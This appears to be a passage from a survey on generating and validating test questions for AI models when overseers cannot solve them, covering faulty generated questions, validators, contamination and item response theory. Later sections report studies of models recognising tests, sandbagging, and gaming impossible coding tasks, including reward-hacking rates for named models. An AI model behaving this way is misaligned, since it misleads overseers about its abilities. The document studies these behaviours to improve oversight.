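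It may not always be possible to close the gap completely. In *On the Construction of One-Way Functions from Average Case Hardness*, Livne (2009) proved, under standard kinds of assumptions, that some sources of hard questions cannot be turned into sources of question-answer pairs that cover the same questions, if there is a limit on how much randomness the new source may use. His example is artificial, and checking its answers takes slightly longer than theorists usually allow. The result rules out a general method within those limits, but there could still be a good generator for integration or any other particular field.

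The best reply to the objection comes from the problem of finding Lyapunov functions, which is harder than integration. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases as a system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, and finding one can prove that the system is stable. No general method for finding them is known, but a setter can work backwards by choosing a function and then constructing a system that it fits. *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) trained models on such pairs and tested them on systems that were generated without a chosen function but that a standard method could solve. The models solved 73 to 75% of these. They did worse on a set with a slightly different task, and adding a small number of forward examples to the training data improved the results.

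*Global Lyapunov functions* also reports that the models discovered Lyapunov functions for new systems. This is closer to the work an overseer cares about, because those systems had no answer key but a proposed function could still be checked. For integrals, *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that training on generated questions improved a model's scores on human-written questions. Backward questions can therefore teach skills that carry over to other problems.

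An overseer could measure the mismatch by giving many solvers both backward questions and a sample of ordinary tasks, then checking whether the solvers rank similarly on both. But the ordinary tasks also need answer keys, which have to come from a person or program that can already solve them. The comparison would therefore cover only the easier tasks, and the overseer would have to assume that the same relationship holds for the harder ones.

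## Checking that a question is well posed

One question that an LLM drafted for Shah and colleagues describes a quarter-circle garden with a radius of 8 metres. A square plot with 8-metre sides lies inside the garden, along its two straight edges. The question asks how many tiles of 64 square centimetres the plot needs. The plot cannot fit in the garden, because its far corner would be about 11.3 metres from the centre of the circle, beyond the 8-metre radius. The calculation still gives an answer of 10,000 tiles, because the plot's area would be 64 square metres, or 640,000 square centimetres.

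A checker with 10,000 as its answer key would run on this question without raising an error. It would accept every solver that ignored the geometry and fail one that pointed out the contradiction. A majority vote would not reveal the fault either, since most solvers would probably agree on 10,000, so catching it would require a validator.

A question built from its answer still needs a validator. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides a value in a problem and asks the solver to recover it. The setter knows the hidden value, but the text may allow other values or accidentally reveal the hidden one. *ReverseMath* therefore has an LLM attempt each draft. The model can return an answer, or report that there is no unique answer or that the text reveals it. *ReverseMath* keeps a draft only if the model's answer equals the hidden value. This check loses much of the advantage of working backwards, because an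 overseer can keep only questions that its own model can solve.

### What goes wrong in generated questions

Shah and colleagues list the faults they kept finding in drafts for MATH². The garden is their example of a nonsensical question, and they give others:

- A question can leave out something the solver needs. One draft asks how high to install a streetlight so that it illuminates two paths, each at 45° to the horizontal. It does not say enough about how the paths rise and where they run relative to the light.
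- A question can have no solution. One draft describes a rectangle with an area of 360. One side comes from the sequence 5, 12, 19, … and the other from 10, 13, 16, …. The only numbers in the first sequence that divide 360 are 5, 12, 40 and 180. The other side would then be 72, 30, 9 or 2, and none of these is in the second sequence.
- A question can require too much calculation. One draft defines a series in sections and asks for the digit sum of the total of its first 100 terms.
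- A question can barely use one of its two skills. Claude 3 Opus had to combine geometry with ratio and proportion, and wrote about a square garden crossed by two paths, each 1 metre wide, with a total area of 36 square metres. If the side is $s$, then $2s - 1 = 36$ and $s = 18.5$, with hardly any use of ratios.
- A model can make up a solution to a question that has none. One draft asks for the angles $\theta$ at which $x = \sin\theta$ solves $x^4 - x^2 - 12 = 0$. The real solutions of the equation are 2 and −2, which a sine never reaches. The model argued that 1 and −1 were the closest possible values and solved for those instead.

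The question about the garden with two paths is well posed, but a correct answer is weak evidence of one of the skills it was supposed to test. Shah and colleagues call this the most prominent failure in their pipeline, and a validator that checks only for contradictions and missing information would not detect it.

The question about the series is ill posed. Shah and colleagues were specifically collecting faulty questions, but they classed this one as technically not wrong, only unsuitable for testing reasoning. The $n$th section is supposed to contain numbers that are divisible by $n$ and by no smaller number except 1. Every multiple of 4 is also divisible by 2, so nothing can go in the fourth section, and the first 100 terms do not exist as described.

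### How common the faults are

For *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025) had five models of different sizes write 10,000 questions based on NuminaMath, a large collection of problems from grade school to university level. In preliminary experiments, fewer than 30% of the questions from general-purpose models such as GPT-4o were faulty. To get more faulty examples for the same money, they had a model select about 4,000 questions, aiming for three it judged faulty for every one it judged sound. At least two mathematics experts then examined each question.

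The resulting test set, ValiMath, has 2,147 questions, of which the experts found 848 (39.5%) to be faulty:

| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
| Two or more conditions contradict each other | 300 |
| A single condition is impossible, such as a negative area | 171 |
| The text contains stray instructions or gives away the answer | 143 |
| Errors in spelling, grammar or notation | 119 |
| A necessary condition is missing | 115 |

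The experts checked each question for stray instructions, then language errors, impossible conditions, contradictions and missing conditions, in that order, and recorded only the first fault they found. Because missing conditions were checked last, they are probably more common than the table shows. The 39.5% figure also can't be used to estimate how often models write faulty questions, because of how the set was assembled.

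The selection gives a rough idea of how accurate a model is when it simply judges whether a question is correct. If the 2,147 questions kept the intended mix, the model had judged about 1,610 of them faulty. Only 848 of the 2,147 were actually faulty, so at most about 53% of its rejections were right.

Fault rates also depend heavily on the model that writes the questions. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, a four-billion-parameter model wrote integration problems together with their answers. The share of these pairs that passed a symbolic check rose from 30.6% to 75.5% after 200 steps of training with the verifier's feedback, which rewarded only valid pairs. These figures are not comparable with ValiMath's, because a pair also fails when the question is sound but the answer is wrong.

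### What automatic validators catch

Shen and colleagues also built a validator, MathQ-Verify. An LLM splits the question into its smallest separate conditions and what it asks for. The validator then checks for the five kinds of fault in the same order as the experts, and keeps only questions that pass every step. Splitting the question lets the validator examine a condition such as "the area is −5" by itself before comparing it with the others.

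Researchers usually measure such a validator by its precision, the share of its detections that are right, and its recall, the share of relevant cases it detects. The F1 score combines the two. On ValiMath, MathQ-Verify's F1 score was 15 percentage points higher than that of a model that judged each question directly. Taking a majority vote over several outputs raised MathQ-Verify's precision to as much as 90%.

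Precision depends on both the validator and the mix of questions. Suppose a validator catches 80% of faulty questions and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. In a set with ValiMath's share of faulty questions, 84% of its rejections would be correct. If only 20% of the questions were faulty, 67% of the same validator's rejections would be correct. An overseer therefore needs to know the two error rates separately, preferably measured on questions as hard as the ones it plans to use.

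Measuring these rates requires questions with known faults, and planting faults is cheaper than hiring experts to find them. *MathDebugger* (2025) includes, for example, a 10 by 5 metre rectangle with a perimeter of 50 metres. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) starts with problems that a strong reasoning model can solve, then has the model add a conflicting condition or change a reasoning step so that it violates a mathematical axiom. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) sometimes plants the contradiction in a partial solution. For example, it replaces $5 \times 3 = 15$ with $5 \times 2 = 10$ in a problem that requires tripling Mike's five face masks.

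Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Anyone who adds up the rectangle's sides will notice that its perimeter should be 30 metres, while the contradiction in the tiled garden is less obvious because the arithmetic works. Also, a set made from problems that one model can solve can't show how a validator handles problems that model can't solve.

A validator can also reject sound questions because they are difficult. *FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, to filter 150,000 generated questions, and the model removed 53% of them as unsolvable. It also rejected about 30% of a sample of 500 human-written questions from MATH, including about half of the questions at the highest difficulty level. Some of the human-written questions may be faulty, but surely not half of the hardest ones.

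The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how many of the generated questions were faulty. If the model wrongly rejected 30% of the sound ones, as it apparently did with MATH, and caught every faulty one, then a third of the generated questions were faulty. The share was higher if the model missed some faulty questions, but it could have been much lower if the generated questions were harder than those in MATH, since the model might then have wrongly rejected more of the sound ones.

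The filter did not make the questions better training material either. Seegmiller and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions to all 150,000 questions averaged 73.0% on GSM8K and MATH, compared with 71.2% for one trained on solutions to the 70,000 that passed the filter. When they cut every set to 45,000 questions, six ways of filtering and choosing solutions, including no filtering, gave averages between 69.1% and 69.8%. Faulty questions seem to do little harm in this kind of training, or else the filter was bad at finding them. They matter more in a test, because each one directly affects the solver's score.

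Validators can fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. As Shah and colleagues added criteria and examples to their validation prompt, models lost track of what they were supposed to check. One draft question about rolling a die four times was meant to combine rational functions with division and remainders. The model instead checked whether it combined probability with number theory, and approved it because it did. The model also approved the answer, 61/2386, which is impossible because four rolls have 1,296 equally likely outcomes and the probability must be a whole number divided by 1,296. Repeating the names of the two skills throughout the prompt nearly eliminated the confusion about which skills to check.

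### Choosing hard questions also chooses faulty ones

Keeping only the questions that a solver fails raises the faulty share, as the earlier example of 100 questions showed, and the effect grows as the solver improves. Suppose that 20% of a setter's drafts are faulty, and that a solver answers 70% of the sound ones correctly and none of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it fails 200 faulty ones and 240 sound ones, so 45% of the kept questions are faulty. A better solver that answers 95% of the sound ones correctly fails only 40 of them, along with the same 200 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share to 83%.

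If we add the validator that catches 80% of faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, 40 faulty drafts and 720 sound ones pass. The better solver fails 36 of the sound ones, so 40 of the 76 remaining questions, or 53%, are still faulty.

More generally, let $f$ be the faulty share of the drafts, $c$ the share of faulty drafts that the validator catches, $r$ the share of sound drafts that it wrongly rejects, and $p$ the share of sound questions that the solver answers correctly. The ratio of faulty to sound questions among those that pass the validator and defeat the solver is

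$$\frac{f}{1-f} \cdot \frac{1-c}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the last factor grows without limit. Raising $p$ from 70% to 95% multiplies the factor by six, so the validator would have to let through only a sixth as many faulty drafts to keep the ratio constant. The last column of the table shows how many faulty drafts a validator must catch to keep faulty questions to at most a tenth of the final set, assuming it still rejects 10% of sound drafts.

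| Sound questions the solver answers | Faulty share without a validator | Faulty share with the validator above | Catch rate needed for a 10% faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 16% | 88% |
| 95% | 83% | 53% | 98% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 99.6% |

Filtering for difficulty therefore gets riskier as models improve, even if neither the setter nor the validator gets any worse.

The validator is also unlikely to make mistakes equally often on easy and hard questions. The filter that Seegmiller and colleagues tested rejected about half of the hardest human-written questions. If the validator in the example wrongly rejected half of the sound questions that the better solver fails, only 20 of them would remain, and the faulty share would rise from 53% to 67%.

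A solver can match the key on a faulty question, as it probably would by answering 10,000 to the question about the tiles. Assuming that solvers always fail faulty questions is therefore too pessimistic about the faulty share. If the better solver matched the key on half of the faulty drafts, the faulty share without a validator would fall from 83% to 71%. But its answers to the other 100 faulty drafts would count as correct and make the solver look better than it is.

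Milder faults, such as unclear wording, can also make a question seem harder than it is. *InfoSynth* (2026), a pipeline that generates coding problems, has a model reword each problem to clarify ambiguous cases. This rewording raised the accuracy of most tested models by 5–15%. People checked 100 reworded problems per dataset and found that the core question was unchanged in all of them. Some of the original difficulty therefore probably came from unclear wording, although spelling out an unusual case can also save the solver from having to think of it.

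One way to reduce the risk of ill-posed questions is to keep only those that the solver sometimes gets right. If a solver's answer matches a key that the setter obtained independently, the question probably makes sense. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* trained its general mathematics solver on questions with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9, after a model judge had also checked them. But this filter excludes every question that the solver always fails, including well-posed ones that would show an overseer the limits of the solver's ability.

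### Faults that come from translation

A wrong translation into a formal language can make a sound question unsolvable. In Lean, a proof assistant, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $0 - 1 = 0$. Suppose someone uses Lean's natural numbers to translate the claim that $n - 1 + 1 = n$ for every whole number $n$. The formal version is false, because the left side is 1 when $n = 0$. No solver can prove it, and an overseer who sees only the failed attempts could mistake it for a hard theorem.

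Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) dealt with such faults in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* when they assembled a set of hard Lean problems. They started with Goedel-Pset-V1, a large collection of automatic translations, mostly of problems from NuminaMath. They first removed problems that one theorem-proving model solved in more than half of its attempts. A stronger model then made eight attempts to prove each remaining problem and eight to prove its negation. If it proved the negation even once, the problem was false and they removed it. They also removed any problem that this model solved more than twice.

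They drew 5,000 of the remaining problems at random. GPT-5 mini labelled each one "solvable", "unknown" or "unsolvable", and they removed those labelled "unsolvable", which left 3,323.

The last filter removed 34% of the problems, but this is not the error rate of translation. The earlier difficulty filters had raised the share of faulty problems by removing many sound ones, as in the calculation above, and the test with negations had then lowered it. GPT-5 mini may also have rejected sound problems that it found too hard, or accepted faulty ones.

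The negation test is the most trustworthy part of this procedure because Lean checks the proof. But the test only finds false statements that the model can disprove, and it doesn't detect a true statement that differs from the original question.

GPT-5 mini is also prompted to count a problem as solvable if its premises contradict each other, since any conclusion then follows. This rule is correct for determining what can be proved, but for an overseer, such a problem is as useless as a false one and harder to notice, because solvers may accept it.

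### Teachers as validators

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriMath*, compared a model's verdicts with those of teachers. They asked Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b for 50 questions each for the Vietnamese Grade 12 mathematics curriculum. The same model wrote, checked and repaired each question, with a different prompt for each role. To be accepted, a draft had to pass three checks in a row, with at most three repairs.

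The repairs sometimes worked well. One draft question was where the curve $h(x) = -x^3/16 + 1$ has slope −3, with −4 as the answer. But the slope, $-3x^2/16$, equals −3 at both 4 and −4. The model found the second solution when it checked the draft, and added the condition $x < 0$.

Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b both produced accepted drafts for 47 of the 50 requests (94%). Teachers then reviewed 44 questions from Qwen3-8B and 39 from gpt-oss-20b without knowing which model had written them, and passed only 56.8% and 56.4%, respectively. Mathematical errors explain little of the gap between the acceptance and pass rates, since the teachers rated about 95% of the questions as mathematically correct. To pass, a question also had to match the curriculum and score at least 4 out of 5 both for clarity and for being at the requested level.

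The teachers could also flag specific errors. Of 32 flags, 14 were for an invalid problem statement and only two for a wrong answer. These counts are hard to reconcile with the correctness ratings, which imply only four or five incorrect questions among the 83. Some teachers may have used the flag for lesser defects, or several may have flagged the same question. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that model approval makes a draft worth reviewing but not ready to use.

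Requiring three approvals from the same model helps less than it might seem to, because the model will probably miss the same fault each time.

The teachers also failed to notice that one question had two correct options. It asks for the plane that contains a certain line and the point (1, −2, 3). The answer key gives option A, $5x - 2y - 3z = 0$, but option C, $-5x + 2y + 3z = 0$, is the same equation with every sign reversed, so it describes the same plane. Two teachers rated the question as mathematically correct. They rejected it because it was unclear, and the errors that Nguyen and colleagues report for it concern the formatting and the worked solution.

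Another of their examples, an unvalidated draft, offers both $e^2 - 1$ and an unevaluated expression equal to it as answer options. Algebra software could detect both faults by comparing the answer options. A validator that only solves the question and compares its result with the key would not check the other options.

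## Generated test sets as a measure of a model

A set of sound questions can still be a poor test. An overseer needs a test that ranks or grades models as a trusted human-made test would, stays out of their training data, and still distinguishes between them as they improve. MATH² ranked models roughly as MATH did, but only after people had changed more than half of its question-answer pairs, a step that a fully automatic test would not include.

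### Early tests written by models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) included a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as whether a model is inclined to seek power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked.

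These questions do not test structured reasoning, because the answer key marks the answer that reveals a disposition, which no program or proof can confirm. But the dataset lets researchers directly compare human-written and model-written questions on the same topic.

*Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking* compared models' answers to human-written and model-written questions and found large gaps. The share of answers showing the tested behaviour differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

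Either set of questions could be at fault for the gap. Both contained errors, including missing answer options and wrong answer keys. A model judge rated the model-written questions higher on average (8.1 out of 10, against 7.2). When a newer model rewrote the dataset, the gap shrank to two or three points, but only after the prompt also steered the model towards the topics of the human-written questions. The choice of topics therefore probably caused part of the original gap.

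### Automatic benchmark builders

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng et al., 2025) describes BenchMaker, which generates test questions from only a description of what to test. An LLM writes a multiple-choice question, a line of reasoning, the options and the answer key, and starts again if it finds an error at any step. It then answers the question several times. If its most frequent answer differs from the key, it compares the reasoning behind each and chooses between them.

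The difficulty of the generated questions was hard to control. On questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, a human-made test of knowledge and reasoning, the difficulty requested in the prompt had a rank correlation of only 0.021 with the error rate of a group of models. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.) How often the LLM's repeated answers disagreed with its own answer key was a better indicator of difficulty, with a correlation of 0.415. BenchMaker uses this count to pick hard questions as examples for writing harder ones. But a wrong key also produces disagreement, so the procedure could favour questions with wrong keys.

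BenchMaker's questions cost about half a cent each. Twelve models' scores on these questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro.

A correlation of 0.967 is less reassuring when models are close together. Suppose that 12 models score from 25% to 80% on a human-made test, five points apart, and that their scores on a generated test differ from these by random amounts. With that correlation, the two scores typically differ by about 4.5 points, and the generated test reverses the order of two neighbouring models more than one time in five. It would still separate strong models from weak ones.

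A correlation can also be high while every score is too high or too low. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), agreement with human-made tests depended on which model wrote the questions. Llama 4 Maverick's questions gave a rank correlation of 0.923, while GPT-4.1 mini's gave 0.742 and overestimated the tested models' abilities.

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,920 coding problems in 20 programming languages, produced by working backwards from the solutions. An LLM turned real code into a working solution and wrote test inputs for it. Running the solution gave the correct outputs, and the LLM then wrote a problem that the solution answers. Chou and colleagues discarded problems that a moderately capable model solved in all ten attempts, and had another model compare the wording of each problem with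 its tests. Running the code ensures that the tests agree with the solution, but only the comparison addresses whether the problem gives a reader enough information to work out what the tests require.

*Human audits*

People can check a sample of generated questions. *RECON* (2026) tests how well AI agents combine facts from long texts about crime, finance and medicine. Annotators reviewed 200 of its questions, and their majority judgement matched the answer key on 86.3%. They flagged 13.2% as ambiguous. *RECON* attributes the mismatches to difficult reasoning rather than faults in the pipeline, because the mismatches cluster in the more complex questions. That may be correct, but people who find a question difficult are not well placed to confirm its answer.

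Model judges are a weak substitute. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gave generated science tests higher average ratings than human-made ones, but these two models had generated the tests themselves. BenchMaker's developers found that a model judge gave harder MATH questions lower soundness ratings, though they had assumed all MATH questions were sound. The judge wrote longer analyses of harder questions, which apparently gave it more opportunities to make a mistake. The developers corrected for this statistically when comparing benchmarks.

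### Whether models do better on their own questions

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model gains from taking a test it wrote. The study divided each model's score by the average score of seven models on the same test, then compared this ratio between the model's own test and a human-made one. On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on the model's own test in mathematics and 0.058 higher in language understanding. For example, a model with an average score on a human-made mathematics test would score about 10% above the average on its own test, or 66% if the average were 60%.

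They then tested three possible causes separately:

- To measure the effect of writing style, each model rephrased human-written questions.
- To measure the effect of the choice of questions, another model, o3-mini, stood in for human annotators and rephrased and answered each model's questions.
- To measure the effect of wrong keys, each model supplied the keys to human-written questions.

In mathematics, style raised the ratio by 0.021, the choice of questions by 0.025 and wrong answer keys by 0.092. These add up to more than the total increase of 0.103, so the effects must overlap, but wrong keys had the largest effect. A model that makes the same mistake when writing the key and when taking the test is marked correct.

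This may explain why other studies disagree about the size of the bias. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) mostly studied translation. A sentence can have many good translations, and the model that wrote the test also graded the results. Every model ranked itself first. *DevBench* (2026) had three models from different companies write 684 coding tasks each and found only a small, statistically insignificant advantage for models from the writer's family. The three sets ranked models similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), which has models look for anomalies in text, found a family advantage of about zero for all four families it examined.

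*Silencer* remedies this by combining several setters, which rephrase each other's questions and see each other's answers before settling on an answer key. The final test then draws more questions from setters whose results agree with those of the combined test. The method raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. However, the weighting could not detect an error that all the setters share, because that error would also make them agree.

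### Leaked and repetitive questions

Some models did worse on nearly all the generated tests than their scores on human-made tests would suggest. Yuan and colleagues traced this to the models having seen the human-made questions in training, which had inflated their scores on those tests. An accurate generated test should disagree with a human-made test whose questions have leaked into training data, so high agreement between the two doesn't always mean the generated test is accurate.

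Contamination is common in older tests. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flagged 45% of the questions it examined in MMLU and 38% in ARC as contaminated. Models scored higher on the flagged questions than on the others in both tests, but slightly lower in AQUA and CQA, so contamination does not always raise scores.

Generated questions can leak too, if the setter repeats questions it has learned. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) compared 420 generated questions with three well-known tests and found little direct copying, but cautions that this doesn't establish what the models saw in training. Generating questions from new source material gives better protection. *EternalMath* (2026) makes questions from theorems in recent mathematics papers and can add more every month.

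However, the new material has to suit the format. *EternalMath* mainly uses theorems that construct something or give a quantity, which a program can check, and acknowledges that this may leave out more abstract fields. It also bases its difficulty levels on current models' performance, so they need revising as models improve.

Repeated questions narrow a test further. *Agents-as-Peers* found the most redundancy among questions on reasoning and logic, at 38%, compared with 2% among creative ones. Repetition also makes a score look more precise than it is. If 38% of a 200-question test added no new information, the test would be only as precise as one with 124 questions, and the standard error of a score near 50% would rise from 3.5 to 4.5 points.

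### Statistics that expose bad questions

If a tenth of the answer keys in a test set are wrong, a perfect solver scores only 90%, and most of a strong solver's apparent errors can come from the keys. For a solver that gets 99% of the correctly keyed questions right and never matches a wrong key, wrong keys account for about 92% of apparent errors.

The best model that Chou and colleagues tested solved 52.4% of AutoCodeBench. They put the current upper bound at 74.8%, apparently the share of problems that at least one model solved. The remaining quarter could be too hard for all the tested models or could be faulty, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

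Educational testing has methods for finding suspicious questions, known as item response theory. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a common version with two numbers for each question $j$. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a solver has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply that chance changes around this point. A solver $m$ with ability $\theta_m$ passes with probability

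$$p_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}.$$

A solver whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty passes 88% of the time when $a_j = 2$ but only 55% when $a_j = 0.2$, so a question with $a_j = 0.2$ hardly separates strong solvers from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that low discrimination implies that some capable models failed the question, which can be a sign that the question is flawed.

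A simpler measure of discrimination is the correlation between whether a solver passes a question and its score on all the other questions. The table applies this measure to six solvers that score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% on the rest of a test.

| Question | Solvers marked correct | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Sound question | The best three | 0.88 |
| Wrong key that only weak solvers match | The worst two | −0.83 |
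| Wrong key that all but the best solver match | All but the best | −0.65 |
| Wrong key that every solver matches | All six | Undefined |

The second question stands out because strong solvers fail it and weak ones pass. The third also has negative discrimination, but that result depends on one solver, and a sound question that the best solver happened to get wrong would look the same. The fourth shows no sign of a problem because every solver passes it, as they would an easy question.

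The scores on the other questions can also be misleading. If most solvers share an error that is also in many of the answer keys, a solver without the error gets a low total score. Questions with correct keys would then have negative discrimination, and an overseer who removed them would make the test worse.

These methods are difficult to apply to language models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that human tests tend to have thousands of test-takers, while tests of language models have many questions and far fewer models. Estimates for individual questions can therefore be unreliable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a question's difficulty estimate becomes unstable when its discrimination is close to zero. In its analysis of MMLU, the subjects with the lowest average discrimination were college mathematics, abstract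 algebra and high-school mathematics.

Low discrimination also doesn't always mean that a question is bad. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) observes that two models with similar overall results can do well on different groups of questions. A question with low discrimination may therefore measure a skill that the rest of the test doesn't cover.

*Comparing the setters*

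*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used discrimination to compare models as test setters. The setters worked from summaries of four existing tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about what other people think. A panel of at least ten models answered the questions, and automatic checks removed broken ones, leaving 14,893 of 16,669.

Among the six main setters, GPT-5 mini had the lowest share of broken questions (3.5%) and the highest average discrimination on the rest (0.301). Qwen3-Next had the highest broken share (14.1%) and the lowest discrimination (0.189). Across all six, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.62, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that many sets seem hard because their questions are invalid or ambiguous. Without GPT-5 mini, however, the correlation is only about −0.15.

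Models that answer questions well do not necessarily write good ones. Zheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the two abilities. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), which has models criticise each other's questions, found 0.69. All 44 questions from GPT-5.2 survived criticism in that study, compared with 8 of 44 from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Surviving criticism shows only that no critic found a fault, so, like a majority vote, it does not guarantee correctness.

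### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested might behave better than usual, or hide a dangerous ability by answering badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier study that asked nine leading models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

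Models' unprompted comments understate this ability. *EvalDetectBench* cites a finding that models without a reasoning stage mention being tested in under 1% of cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In all six, a simple statistical classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

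Generated tests may be especially easy for models to recognise as tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists artificial details, such as made-up websites or simplified variable names, and memories of well-known tests among the cues that models use. Models can't recognise new questions from memory, but those questions can easily contain artificial details. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that some recognition may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use.

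Recognising a test affects a model's result only if the model then behaves differently. A mathematics problem usually looks like a test, and a model that tries its best will get the same score whether it notices or not. The concern is greater if the model writing the questions is also untrustworthy. *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking* suggests that a deceptive model could write easy questions, or hide hints in the answer options to help other models pass.

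### Tasks that no solver can complete honestly

An overseer can detect some gaming by including tasks that have no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a model to change the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might require a function to return 4 while the changed test checks for 5. The solvers could see the tests and were told to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore shows that a solver broke the instructions.

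An impossible task suits an overseer who cannot do the original one, since an honest solver's score is known in advance to be zero. The overseer still has to check that the task is impossible. For tasks based on real software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran each changed test on the original solution and on code with no solution added. They removed any task that either version passed, which was 8.8% of tasks with one changed value and 3.4% of those with an added contradiction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later left out 54 and 66 of the 348 tasks in the two groups because the changes had broken the test files. Counting broken tasks would probably make solvers look more honest than they are, since even a solver that tried to game one might fail.

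GPT-5 gamed 76% of the software-project tasks with one changed value, but only 2.9% of the corresponding short programming tasks. More capable models generally gamed more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, reports a more recent decline: when the prompt did not discourage gaming, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

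The gaming rate depends as much on the setting as on the model. On short tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's gaming rate from 92% to 1%. On the software projects with contradictory tests, letting it stop and flag the task for a person reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

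Gaming can inflate a model's score on ordinary tasks. A solver that honestly completes 60% of tasks and games half of the rest would score 80%. The gaming rate on impossible tasks does not directly measure this inflation, because a solver may cheat less often when it can find a real solution. It may also recognise an impossible task as a test for cheating and cheat less than it would on ordinary tasks, so a low rate is weaker evidence of honesty than a high rate is of gaming.

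## Questions that test a single answer

A model that scores 95% on a sound test still gets one question in twenty wrong, and the score doesn't show which one. An overseer who has to rely on a particular answer but can't judge it directly can ask further questions about it.

### Answers that have to fit together

An overseer can sometimes prove that a model has made a mistake without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team cannot win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

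Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. A consistency check consists of a relation $P$ between questions and a relation $Q$ that must then hold between their correct answers. A model $f$ passes the check on questions $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ if

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots).$$

One of their checks uses Bayes' rule. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

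$$\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A),$$

because both sides equal the probability that both events happen. Suppose a model answers four separate questions with $\Pr(A) = 0.4$, $\Pr(B) = 0.3$, $\Pr(A \mid B) = 0.8$ and $\Pr(B \mid A) = 0.3$. Each number could be right, but the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.12. Changing any one of the four would remove the contradiction, for example raising $\Pr(B \mid A)$ to 0.6 or lowering $\Pr(B)$ to 0.15. The check therefore proves that there is an error but does not locate it.

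Fluri and colleagues measured this kind of violation by the square root of the difference, which is 0.35 here, and counted anything above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 58.8% of the Bayes' rule sets, not much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 68.6%. On pairs of opposite questions, which are simpler, the rate fell from 52.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10.9% for GPT-4. The opposite pairs came from an existing dataset. People and GPT-4 wrote the Bayes' rule questions, and people filtered the ones GPT-4 wrote.

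These models were probably worse forecasters than people, so Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people do. Leela rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A program generated 200,000 positions without pawns, then rotated and mirrored them, which cannot change who should win. Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of the positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

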